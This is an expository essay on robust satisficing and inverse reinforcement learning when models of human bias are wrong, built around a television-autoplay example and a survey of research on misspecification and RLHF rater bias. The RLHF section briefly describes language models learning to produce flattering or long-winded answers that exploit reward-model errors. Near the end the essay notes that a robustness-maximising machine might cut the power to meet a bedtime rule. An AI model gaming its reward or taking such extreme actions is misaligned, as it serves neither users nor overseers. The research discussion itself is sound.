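# Robust satisficing as a guarantee against harm from wrong models of human irrationality

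## Learning what people want from imperfect choices

Robust satisficing is a rule for making decisions with a model that may be wrong. Someone who follows it sets the lowest acceptable outcome, then picks the option that can tolerate the most error in the model without falling below it. Engineers and conservation planners already use the rule. It might also be useful in artificial intelligence, because a system meant to serve people has to work out what they want, largely by watching what they do. People overeat, put things off and stay up too late, so the system needs a model of how their behaviour relates to what they want. Every such model is wrong to some degree, and an AI that acts on a wrong one can harm a person while trying to do what it believes is good for them.

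### Why behaviour, and why a model

People cannot give a machine a complete description of what they want. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell concludes from this that a machine should start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. The difficulty arises even in everyday tasks. In their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat the example that nobody has a ready formula for training a robot to scramble an egg.

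The missing formula is a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. Chess has an easy one, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but there is no equally easy one for eggs or evenings at home.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and uses a model of the person to infer a reward function that would account for it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, set out the problem in 2000 for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, which describes how travellers trade off traffic,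 distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%.

An observer who sees a driver take the coast road can't infer the driver's tastes without assuming something about how tastes produce routes, such as that drivers always take the road they like best, or that they usually do. An assumed rule linking what a person wants to what the person does is called a *human model*. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three most common ones: perfect optimality, the Boltzmann-rational model described below, and a close mathematical relative of the Boltzmann model. All three are very simple. Skalse and Abate think it unrealistic to expect any behavioural model to be free of error, except perhaps in narrow domains.

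*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The eating looks the same in both cases, so a host who reads it as a preference may make things worse while trying to be kind. The paper builds this problem into a mathematical model of an online platform whose only goal is the user's welfare. The platform can still go wrong, because it assumes that longer sessions mean happier users.

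### Noise and bias

The most commonly used human model, the *Boltzmann-rational model*, allows for only one sort of mistake. It assumes that people choose better options more often, and a parameter β sets how reliably they do so. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. Someone with a middling β who slightly prefers tea to coffee will order coffee fairly often, but will rarely order a drink they strongly dislike.

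This model is now used well beyond robotics and route planning. Developers of language models commonly train them on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the Boltzmann assumption is standard there too, and developers usually treat β as a single fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall. The model assumes an oddly high level of skill. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that to choose with exactly these probabilities, a person would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly and then make errors only in choosing.

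The model leaves out *bias*, a systematic pull on choices that does not reflect what the person values. The last handful of chips is an example. Noise scatters choices around the better option, so an observer can still identify that option with enough observations, but bias pushes the same way every time, so more observations only strengthen the evidence for the wrong conclusion. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models many biases mathematically, including short-sightedness, over-optimism, loss aversion and the illusion of control. In its simulations, treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than drawing no inference.

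For *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), researchers took 76 regular Netflix users in the United States and randomly assigned half of them to switch off autoplay, which starts the next episode after about five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. Over 10 to 17 days, switching it off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day relative to the other group and shortened the average session by nearly 18 minutes. The episodes were just as good without autoplay. The only differences were that viewers had to start the next one themselves and that the gap between episodes grew by about 24 seconds.

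The participants' own opinions make it hard to treat those 21 minutes as pure bias. Before the experiment, 62% of them disliked the idea of content continuing automatically, though all of them had autoplay on. Afterwards, about half of those who had switched it off planned to switch it back on, and many gave convenience as the reason. One did not want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote. Comfort has real value, so some of the extra viewing may reflect what participants valued and some may reflect bias, but we can't tell from the viewing logs or the questionnaires how much is due to each.

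Commercial recommenders do not try to divide it. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix's system optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, as proxies for whether members stay subscribed in the long run. Regulators have begun to treat the pull as a possible harm. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission named autoplay among the features at issue in its case against Meta.

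### One choice and three policies

Suppose a person chooses each evening between watching another episode (A) and going to bed (B), and picks A on 80% of evenings. An AI that runs the television tries to do what is good for this person.

Let Δ be how much better A is than B by the person's own considered standard, the one the person would endorse on reflection and not just at eleven at night. If Δ is negative, bed is better. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same choice when they take the preferences of the forward-looking, long-run self as the real ones. That is a substantive assumption, and a viewer who calmly decides to switch autoplay back on is a reminder that the considered standard need not be the austere one. Let b be a pull towards A that reflects no value at all: the cliffhanger, the countdown, the distance to the remote. The chance that the person picks A is then

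P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ + b))).

With b = 0 this is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options. The AI's estimates are β = 1 and b = 0, so it can read Δ straight off the behaviour. Dividing the chance of A by the chance of B gives the odds, exp(β(Δ + b)), and taking the logarithm leaves β(Δ + b). This is the two-option case of a general relation that Rawat and Rust give, in which the log-odds between two choices equal the difference in their values. Here the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the AI infers

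Δ = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

The AI can play the next episode automatically, ask each evening what the person would like, or do nothing. Doing nothing has a value of zero. Autoplay has the full value of the episode, Δ, which can be positive or negative. Asking has a value of 0.4 + 0.2Δ, where 0.4 is a fixed benefit from the pause and the chance to decide, and 0.2Δ is a fifth of the episode's value. These figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

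| Policy | Worth to the person | Worth on the AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Δ | 1.386 |
| Ask each evening | 0.4 + 0.2Δ | 0.677 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Autoplay's estimated value is about twice that of asking, so an AI that maximises expected value under its human model will switch it on.

Now suppose that the pull is real and that b = 2. The person still picks A on 80% of evenings, since behaviour depends only on the sum Δ + b, which is still 1.386. But Δ is now 1.386 − 2 = −0.614, so going to bed is better for the person. Autoplay leaves them worse off than if the AI had done nothing, while asking is still worth 0.277.

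An error in β matters less than an error in b, because a large enough b can turn a good episode into a bad one and no positive β can. Behaviour in this family of models depends on the reward only through its product with β, so a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Setting β = 1 is therefore mostly a choice of unit. It can still affect the decision, because the 0.4 in the value of asking is in the same unit. If b were 0 and β were really above about 2.8, Δ would drop below 0.5 and asking would beat autoplay.

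### Wrong in form, and without odds

The AI's mistake in the case of b = 2 is due to *misspecification*, which means that the true link between wants and behaviour differs from the human model, however one sets the model's parameters. For example, someone who values the episode and bed equally (Δ = 0) but feels a pull of b = 1 picks the episode about 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability is 50% for every β, so tuning β cannot correct the error.

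A longer record of evenings would not help. If the AI watched for ten years, it would learn the 80% more precisely, but the 80% determines only the sum of value and pull. Rawat and Rust describe the general problem, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. They also describe the usual remedy, which is to assume that the value of one option is already known, and report a study of serialised fiction that does this by setting the reader's payoff from stopping to zero. That assumption gives a number for the next episode but does not show how much of it is value and how much is pull.

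The AI could put probabilities on b and average over them, as a Bayesian would recommend, but the evenings on record would never correct those probabilities. Every way of splitting 1.386 between Δ and b predicts the same choices, so the AI would keep whatever opinion about the split it started with. Other evidence might help, such as what the person says the next morning or does when no countdown is running, though interpreting that evidence also requires a model of the human. Uncertainty for which no trustworthy probabilities are available is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. Anyone can work out the odds on a fair roulette wheel, but nobody has comparable odds that this viewer's pull towards one more episode is above 1.

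### Two senses of "guarantee"

If the AI cannot know b and has no probabilities for it, the next best thing would be a policy with some guarantee against harm. Such guarantees come in two strengths, and mistaking one for the other causes much confusion.

An *unconditional guarantee* holds whatever the truth about the person turns out to be. In the example, where harm means a value below 0, only doing nothing has this guarantee. Its value is 0 for every b, so it also never helps the person. The value of autoplay has no lower limit, because a larger pull always means a lower Δ. The value of asking has no lower limit either, although it falls only a fifth as fast.

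A *conditional guarantee* has the form "acceptable if the model errs by no more than h", where h might be the furthest that b can lie from 0. Such a guarantee can be correct without showing that the model's error is within h. Skalse and Abate's results are conditional in this way. They call a human model robust to a given departure if any algorithm built on the model is certain to learn a reward function equivalent to the true one from data that depart from the model in that way. Whether real people depart from the model in that way is a separate empirical question.

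Robust satisficing gives a conditional guarantee that a policy's outcome stays acceptable as long as the model's error is no larger than h. The rule picks the policy with the largest such h. It needs no probabilities for b, which makes it attractive when there are none to trust. It remains open whether this can bound the harm an AI does when its model of human error is wrong, or whether it only restates the danger as a number h that nobody can compare with the real error.

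## How far a wrong model of human error can mislead

In the television example, an error in b (the pull towards another episode) can by itself make autoplay harmful, but an error in β (how reliably the viewer chooses) cannot.

### An error in β and an error in b

Suppose there is no pull and only β is wrong. The log-odds of watching, ln 4, then equal βΔ, so Δ = ln 4/β. A viewer with β = 0.5 chooses erratically and must like the next episode a lot (Δ ≈ 2.77) to pick it on 80% of evenings. For a viewer with β = 5, a mild preference (Δ ≈ 0.28) is enough. Δ is positive for every positive β, so autoplay always leaves the viewer better off than doing nothing would. The AI may still miss a better policy, but the loss is limited because asking can't beat autoplay by 0.4 or more while Δ is positive.

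An error in b has no such limit. With β = 1, Δ = ln 4 − b, so autoplay stops being the best policy once b exceeds 0.886 and does harm once b exceeds 1.386.

When both parameters are wrong, Δ = ln 4/β − b, so autoplay becomes harmful once its pull, b, exceeds ln 4/β. At β = 2 this threshold is 0.693, half its value at β = 1. An error in β, though harmless alone, can therefore make a much smaller error in b harmful.

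The five viewers below all watch another episode on 80% of evenings. The AI cannot tell them apart, and it switches autoplay on for all of them.

| True β | True b | Δ (also the value of autoplay) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.277 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.386 | 0.477 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.307 | 0.339 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.614 | 0.277 |

An unknown is *identifiable* if enough of the available kind of data could single out its true value. Here neither Δ nor b is identifiable, because the viewing record determines at most their sum.

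### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that picking the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well does not work for inferring a person's wants and biases. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality, so it is a human model in its most general form. The observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

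Without further assumptions, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. To compare these pairs by simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of each by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations are then close to the simplest possible. The person may want nothing and merely behave as observed; they may be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do; or they may want the reverse of everything they do and be perfectly bad at getting it. These explanations are simple because a program that already contains the behaviour needs only a few more lines to describe any of them.

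The most troubling result is that simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Reversing two signs in the true explanation, however long it is, gives another in which the person has the opposite wants and pursues them backwards. This second explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. In the television example, β = −1 and Δ = −1.386 also give 80%. The reassuring result about β depended on β being positive, and the viewing record does not establish that either.

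Parts of the argument are less secure. It assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design one in which a single letter encodes the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that a real description of bias would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to make simplicity an unsafe guide.

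People often agree in their judgments of what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observing behavior alone could not supply these beliefs. One such assumption is that a countdown adds nothing to the value of an episode.

Economists face a wider version of the same problem because, as Rawat and Rust explain, people's choices also don't settle what they believe about the world or how patient they are about the future. Beliefs are easier to infer when the rewards are known, as they are in a tennis game but not in an evening at home. In tennis, researchers can give the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then use the serves to infer what the server believes.

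### How much error the standard models tolerate

Any normative assumption will be somewhat wrong. This would matter little if small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred wants. In 2023, Skalse and Abate determined which errors each standard model can tolerate under two criteria. The lenient criterion requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The strict criterion requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine cannot find the optimal policy and has to use a merely good one.

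The model of people as perfectly optimal tolerates no error under either standard. The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. Under the lenient standard, it tolerates anyone who takes every available action at least occasionally and the best one most often, whatever the exact probabilities. Under the strict standard, it tolerates only a wrong β. The *maximal-causal-entropy* model assumes that people seek reward plus a bonus for varying their behaviour. Under the strict standard, it tolerates only a wrong weight on that bonus. Skalse and Abate place it between the other two models overall.

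The viewer with b = 2 fails even the lenient condition, because the option they choose most often is the worse one. The viewer with β = 1 and b = 1 passes, because the episode is better than bed and they choose it most often. Yet autoplay is the wrong policy for this viewer, since asking is worth 0.477 and autoplay 0.386. The AI has an option that the viewer never had, and to rank it the AI needs the size of Δ as well as its sign. Skalse and Abate also prove that if actions have different consequences in the new setting, none of the three can guarantee a reward function with the right optimal policies, even when the human model is exactly right.

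None of the models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how quickly a person's concern for future rewards fades) or to wrong dynamics (what actions lead to). In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct result, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023.

For that proof, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaces Skalse and Abate's yes-or-no standards with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in reverse order. The paper shows that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the dynamics can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two rankings are almost unrelated. A wrong β is again the exception and does no damage.

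The result for discount rates depends on rewards that do not affect behaviour. If a person who values the next step at 0.9 of the present one gains a reward of 90 on entering a room and loses 100 one step later, the two cancel exactly, and the person behaves as if neither existed. An observer who assumes 0.91 counts a net loss of 1. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, the person would behave the same way, but the observer would count a net loss of 1,000, large enough to outweigh everything else in the reward function. Skalse and Abate say that ruling out such enormous hidden rewards might rule out the problem, but that one would then have to be sure the true reward function was still among those allowed.

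Another of their theorems shows that slight changes in the observed behaviour can almost completely reverse the inferred reward function, under any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward. Suppose two viewers are nearly indifferent to watching. With b = 0, the one with Δ = 0.01 watches on 50.25% of evenings, and the one with Δ = −0.01 on 49.75%. They behave almost identically but have opposite reward functions, so the distance between those functions is the largest possible. Yet if an AI mistook one viewer for the other and switched on autoplay, the viewer would lose only 0.01 an evening. A large error in the inferred reward function need not mean a large harm, because the distance doesn't measure how much is at stake.

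### When a better human model gives a better inference

Some earlier work had reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examined whether the error in an inferred reward function shrinks as the human model improves. They describe the reward function by a few numbers and measure its error by the squared distance between the inferred and true numbers. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

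Hong and colleagues' first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, as in steering. They prove that for any set of observed actions, there is a possible human who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet causes the observer to make a reward error of more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer doesn't know whether high or low numbers bring the person more reward. The person benefits from low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny range next to 1, and the one observed choice falls in that range. The observer therefore concludes that the person wants high numbers. They regard such cases as contrived because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer happens to see.

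The good news needs two assumptions. One is that the data would single out a unique reward function if the observer had the correct human model. The other, *strong log-concavity*, means roughly that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has lost appeal never regains it. If a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not send them back to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

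expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model,

where c measures how sharply the likelihood of the observed actions curves as the reward parameters change, and the average is over the situations that the person actually visits. Hong and colleagues also give a simple exception. On a three-by-three grid, moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between, so a sensible person's choices violate the assumption.

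They then bound the model error for two biases, short-sightedness and mistaken beliefs about what actions do. Each bound is proportional to the size of the bias, but the constant can be large. For short-sightedness, it includes a factor of 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)), where γ and γ′ are the assumed and true discount factors. With both near 0.98, the correct value in their grid experiments, that factor is about 2,500.

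The experiments were more encouraging than the constants, because small errors in the human model consistently came with small errors in the inferred reward. In one set, simulated people crossed three grids towards a goal worth 3, with a safer stopping place worth 1 on the way and a 30% chance that any move would go astray. Some underestimated that chance and others were short-sighted. In the video game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from how simulated pilots flew. Some pilots misjudged their engines, and others were still learning.

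Hong and colleagues also recruited 10 people to fly the lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human. They then moved the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards this program, and the reward error fell as the model improved. This is rare evidence from real mistakes, though it comes from 10 people and a reward function with one unknown number. The researchers knew where the landing pad was, so they could check the inferred reward.

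Skalse and Abate object to both the assumptions and the distance measure that Hong and colleagues use. They argue that in most real cases many reward functions fit equally well, and that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity usually holds. They also point out that two reward functions can be very close in squared distance and still rank all policies in opposite orders. The papers disagree less than they seem to, because Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function and report the worst case, while Hong and colleagues restrict the possibilities and bound the average.

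The television AI cannot calculate the right-hand side of the bound, because it depends on the model's error at the true reward, which the AI does not know. If b = 2, the true Δ is −0.614, and at that value the AI's model predicts that the viewer will watch on 35% of evenings. The viewer watches on 80%, so the model is badly wrong. But the AI checks its model at the Δ it has inferred, 1.386, where the model predicts exactly 80% and seems to have no error.

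### Biases that reveal wants, and options nobody considered

In simulations by Chan and colleagues, irrational people often revealed more about what they wanted than rational people did, provided that the observer had the right model of the irrationality. One simulation had a driver merging into traffic under four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and the observer learned about half of what there was to know about their reward function.

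Ordinary noise can help in the same way. A perfectly rational viewer would watch every evening whether Δ was 1.386 or 0.01. The AI can estimate how much a Boltzmann-rational viewer likes the episode only because that viewer sometimes goes to bed.

Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who assumes the right kind of bias but the wrong amount often does well. They simulated short-sighted people in two ways, and an observer who assumed the wrong version still did better than one who assumed only noise. In the television example, an AI that guesses b = 1 when the truth is b = 2 will infer Δ = 0.386 and correctly choose to ask. If there is no pull, the same guess leaves the viewer worse off, with 0.677 from being asked instead of 1.386 from autoplay. The AI also has to know which way the pull goes, which is a normative assumption.

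The observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because they never notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

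Similarly, suppose the viewer thinks of going to bed on only 30% of evenings, and on those evenings watches another episode one time in three. They watch on all the other evenings, so the total is 70% + 10% = 80%. When they do compare the options, the odds are two to one in favour of bed, so Δ = −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. Nothing pulls them towards the episode when they choose. The AI mistakenly counts evenings without a choice as choices, which causes as large an error as a pull of about 2.08 would.

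Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch between the options a simulated person had and those the robot assumed, using four grids with patches of lava. Most did little damage on average, and some even helped. The worst kind occurred when the person and the robot's list each had options the other lacked, and the best option was one the robot wrongly assumed the person had. The person might then pick the least bad of several poor routes, and if that was the worst route on the robot's list, the robot would infer that the person wanted a long walk through lava. The average loss was 2.06 for this kind, and no more than 0.23 for the two kinds most like it. A few large losses account for much of that average, since the median loss was zero and the largest was nearly 25. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people had many options. That advice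 would not help the viewer who never thinks of bed, because the AI's list of the viewer's options is already too long.

### Separating wants from biases by intervening

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the limits of passive observation more exact by studying what an observer can learn from someone who is still working out how to act. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, the behaviour reveals which action the person prefers in each situation but, in general, nothing about how strongly they prefer it. Assuming Boltzmann rationality makes it possible to bound the error in the inferred reward, but those bounds are guaranteed only if the assumption is correct.

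*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that when two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that relies only on the records must choose the wrong action at least half the time in at least one of them. For example, autoplay is best for the viewer with β = 1 and b = 0, while asking is best for the viewer with β = 1 and b = 2. Their records look the same, so the AI chooses autoplay with the same probability for both. If that probability is above one half, the AI usually fails the second viewer, and if it is below one half, the first. The AI could tell the two apart if it had reliable statements from the person, interventions, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds.

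Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied interventions on a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results, but may perceive those results wrongly. If a user sees every success correctly but mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that succeeds 20% of the time will seem to succeed 60% of the time. This user behaves exactly like one who sees every result correctly and whose option succeeds 60% of the time. The researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 simulated histories of each type, some 800 choices long, and the classifiers distinguished the two types no better than chance.

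Confirmation bias is easier to expose, at least when the observer can intervene. A user with this bias discounts failures that contradict what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues let the observer secretly force an option to fail. Unbiased users soon stopped choosing it, while biased users kept choosing it. After 16 rounds of forced choices and failures, the behaviour of the two groups was at least 90% distinct. A gentler version, in which users chose freely, took 27 rounds. Whether an observer could detect the bias without intervening is still unknown.

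The method can fail completely for a fixed bias that does not depend on what the user believes, such as the pull in the television example. Biechy and colleagues also say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, that their simulations do not show how people behave, and that real systems should never fabricate outcomes.

A television's AI can intervene more honestly by leaving autoplay off for a while, as half the viewers in the Netflix experiment did. This can show how a feature affects choices, but the AI still needs a normative assumption to judge which choices were better.

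### People who rate language models

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use raters' comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to score highly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that this method assumes raters are rational and judge in line with their long-term goals. A tired rater who clicks at random lowers β, while one who reliably favours confident or flattering answers adds a bias, b. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* adjusts β for each comparison so that suspect judgements count for less, but lowering β only weakens a biased judgement and does not reverse it.

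*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses its own version of the sum Δ + b. The score of an answer is r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the answer's true acceptability, s is a spurious component, and α is the weight on q. If α = 0.4, a sound but plain answer with q = 1 and s = 0 scores 0.4, while a poor answer with q = 0 and s = 1 scores 0.6, so training favours the poor one. The paper also constructs a case in which training makes acceptable answers rarer even though the reward model seemed to predict acceptability well.

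Training a language model to score well on a reward model changes which answers the reward model has to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward model may be accurate on the answers used to build it but inaccurate on those that the language model learns to produce. Because training favours high scores, including those that are high by mistake, the language model can end up producing repetitive, long-winded or exaggerated answers that score well but that people judge poorly. The survey treats this as a case of making decisions with a misspecified model.

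The errors may also be concentrated in a small part of the data. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers raters who give biased feedback on only some questions, and two possible reward functions that differ only on those questions. How hard it is to tell the two apart depends on how common such questions are, how strong the bias is and how much the reward functions differ. If the affected questions are 2% of the total, a reward model can get them all wrong and still be right 98% of the time. More comparisons from raters who share the bias would not reveal the problem.

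## Satisficing and the choice of an acceptable outcome

More data will not correct the television's human model, but the AI can choose a policy in a way that depends less on the model's accuracy. To find the best policy, the AI needs a model that ranks the policies correctly, whereas an acceptable policy only has to meet a set requirement. A policy that exceeds the requirement by a wide margin according to the model will still meet it if the model is somewhat wrong. Seeking an outcome that meets a set requirement, rather than the best outcome, is called *satisficing*. The word has several meanings, and an argument for satisficing in one sense may not support it in another.

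### What satisficing means

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for a way of searching in which a person decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that qualifies. A viewer satisfices by scrolling through a film menu and playing the first title that looks decent, which makes sense because checking every title would use up the evening.

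In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote argued, more contentiously, that a person may reasonably settle for a good-enough option even when they know of a better one that takes no more effort to get. For example, someone might sell a house for a large sum even though they could just as easily get a higher price. Simon's reason for settling doesn't apply here, because settling saves no work.

Robust satisficing also compares options that are already known, but it ranks them by how much error they can tolerate while remaining good enough. It therefore maximises robustness. Yakov Ben-Haim, the engineer who developed info-gap analysis, accepts this in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012). He contrasts satisficing with choosing the option whose predicted outcome is best. Both may involve optimising in the mathematical sense, but a satisficer aims only for an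 adequate outcome.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, see no problem with this kind of maximising. Someone who chooses between two flats by counting the points on which each is better is maximising a count, and few would object to that. Mogensen and Thorstad add that robustness need not be the only test, so a person can still choose the best of several equally robust policies on other grounds. This avoids Slote's odd house sale.

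### Why not optimise robustly?

Mogensen and Thorstad ask why someone who cares about robustness should look for a policy that is merely good enough, rather than the one that is best under the widest range of assumptions. They study the satisficing norm as it appears in Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, and set info-gap analysis aside. Analysts using this method simulate each strategy in many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well across them. In 2000, for example, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a mix of the two under 1,611 combinations of assumptions. They could instead have counted the futures in which each strategy came first, which requires no standard for "good enough".

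Mogensen and Thorstad answer by treating the choice as an election in which each probability distribution that fits the evidence is a voter. Counting the distributions under which a policy is best amounts to *plurality voting*, where each voter names one favourite. Counting those under which it is good enough amounts to *approval voting*, where voters approve as many candidates as they like. A well-known flaw of plurality voting is that similar candidates split the vote.

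The same flaw appears in the television example if the voters are ten possible values of the pull, b = 0.1, 0.3, ..., 1.9. Autoplay is best for the four values below 0.886 and asking is best for the other six, so asking wins. Suppose the television can ask either aloud or with a message on the screen. If the six voters divide evenly between these, autoplay wins with four votes to three for each way of asking, although nothing about autoplay or the viewer has changed. Under approval voting with a requirement of 0.2, autoplay gets six votes and each way of asking gets all ten.

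This argument works only if the requirement is a fixed level. Analysts who use the RAND method usually define "good enough" by *regret*, the gap in performance between a strategy and the best one available in the same future. At b = 0.1, asking falls 0.63 short of autoplay, which might be too much regret to accept. On a television without autoplay, asking would have no regret. So adding or removing one option can still change which of the others is chosen. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend an absolute threshold instead, and give another reason for it. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would involve no regret if nobody could have prevented it, but it would still be a catastrophe.

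Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to have settled the question. They think the strongest obstacle to their case is that some voting methods that need no threshold may be better than approval voting. They also worry that counting voters implicitly introduces probabilities.

Info-gap analysis measures how far the truth can move from a single best estimate before a policy fails. It involves no voters, so the voting argument does not directly apply, but there is a simpler reason to satisfice. If a policy counted as failing once it was no longer the best one, checking robustness would never change the AI's decision. Autoplay, for example, is best at the estimate of b = 0 and stays best up to b = 0.886. Asking is not the best policy even at b = 0, so it has no robustness of this kind, and neither does any other policy that is not best on the estimates. Such a policy can be more robust than autoplay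 only if the AI is willing to accept less than the best outcome.

### Who sets the requirement

The policy that robust satisficing favours can depend on the requirement. At a requirement of 0.2, autoplay stays acceptable up to b = 1.186 and asking up to b = 2.386, so robust satisficing favours asking. At 0.6, the limits are 0.786 for autoplay and 0.386 for asking, so it favours autoplay. At 0 or below, doing nothing is acceptable for any b, so no other policy can be more robust.

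In some of Ben-Haim's examples, the requirement is easy to find. A regulator may insist that the probability of failure be less than one in a million per year. The owner of a firm may at first want it to last as long as possible but, on reflection, be satisfied with another 40 years. Stockbrokers may advertise that they maximise their clients' wealth, but they need to beat other brokers. Their requirement depends on how their competitors do, so it is not the fixed level that Mogensen and Thorstad recommend.

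It is less obvious who should set the requirement for an evening at home. A company that profits from longer viewing has a reason to set it at a level that favours autoplay. In this example that level is high, so the company could appear to be holding itself to a demanding standard. The viewer is the natural person to choose, but may choose differently at breakfast and at eleven at night. If the AI inferred the requirement from behaviour, it would again need a model of the human.

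### In what units

Suppose the viewer sets the requirement at 0.2, and the AI uses its inferred reward function to check whether each evening meets it. Autoplay scores 1.386 whatever the value of b. Because the inferred reward depends on the human model, an error in that model also affects any requirement stated in that reward. The AI will therefore record that autoplay is well above the requirement even when it harms the viewer.

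Robust satisficing applies the requirement to the true value under each possible b. This is the right quantity, but nobody can observe it to check whether an evening was acceptable. Its scale is also uncertain. If there is no pull but β is 10, the same viewing record implies that the episode's true value is only 0.139, so autoplay fails the requirement.

The requirement could instead refer to something observable, such as having the television off by midnight on six nights out of seven. The AI would still have to predict how the viewer responds to autoplay, but it could correct that prediction with data. The Netflix experiment measured this kind of response.

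Data can't show that midnight is the right hour, though. A viewer who breaks the rule to finish a series with a visiting friend may have a better evening for it. Choosing the rule still requires a normative assumption, but the viewer can read and change this one much more easily than a parameter inside a human model.

A machine can also meet an observable requirement in ways that nobody wants. If the requirement is that the television be off by midnight, the most robust action may be to cut the power at eleven. A machine that maximises robustness over a wide range of actions may find extreme ones, so its designer also has to limit how it may meet the requirement.

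### Satisficers that turn into maximisers

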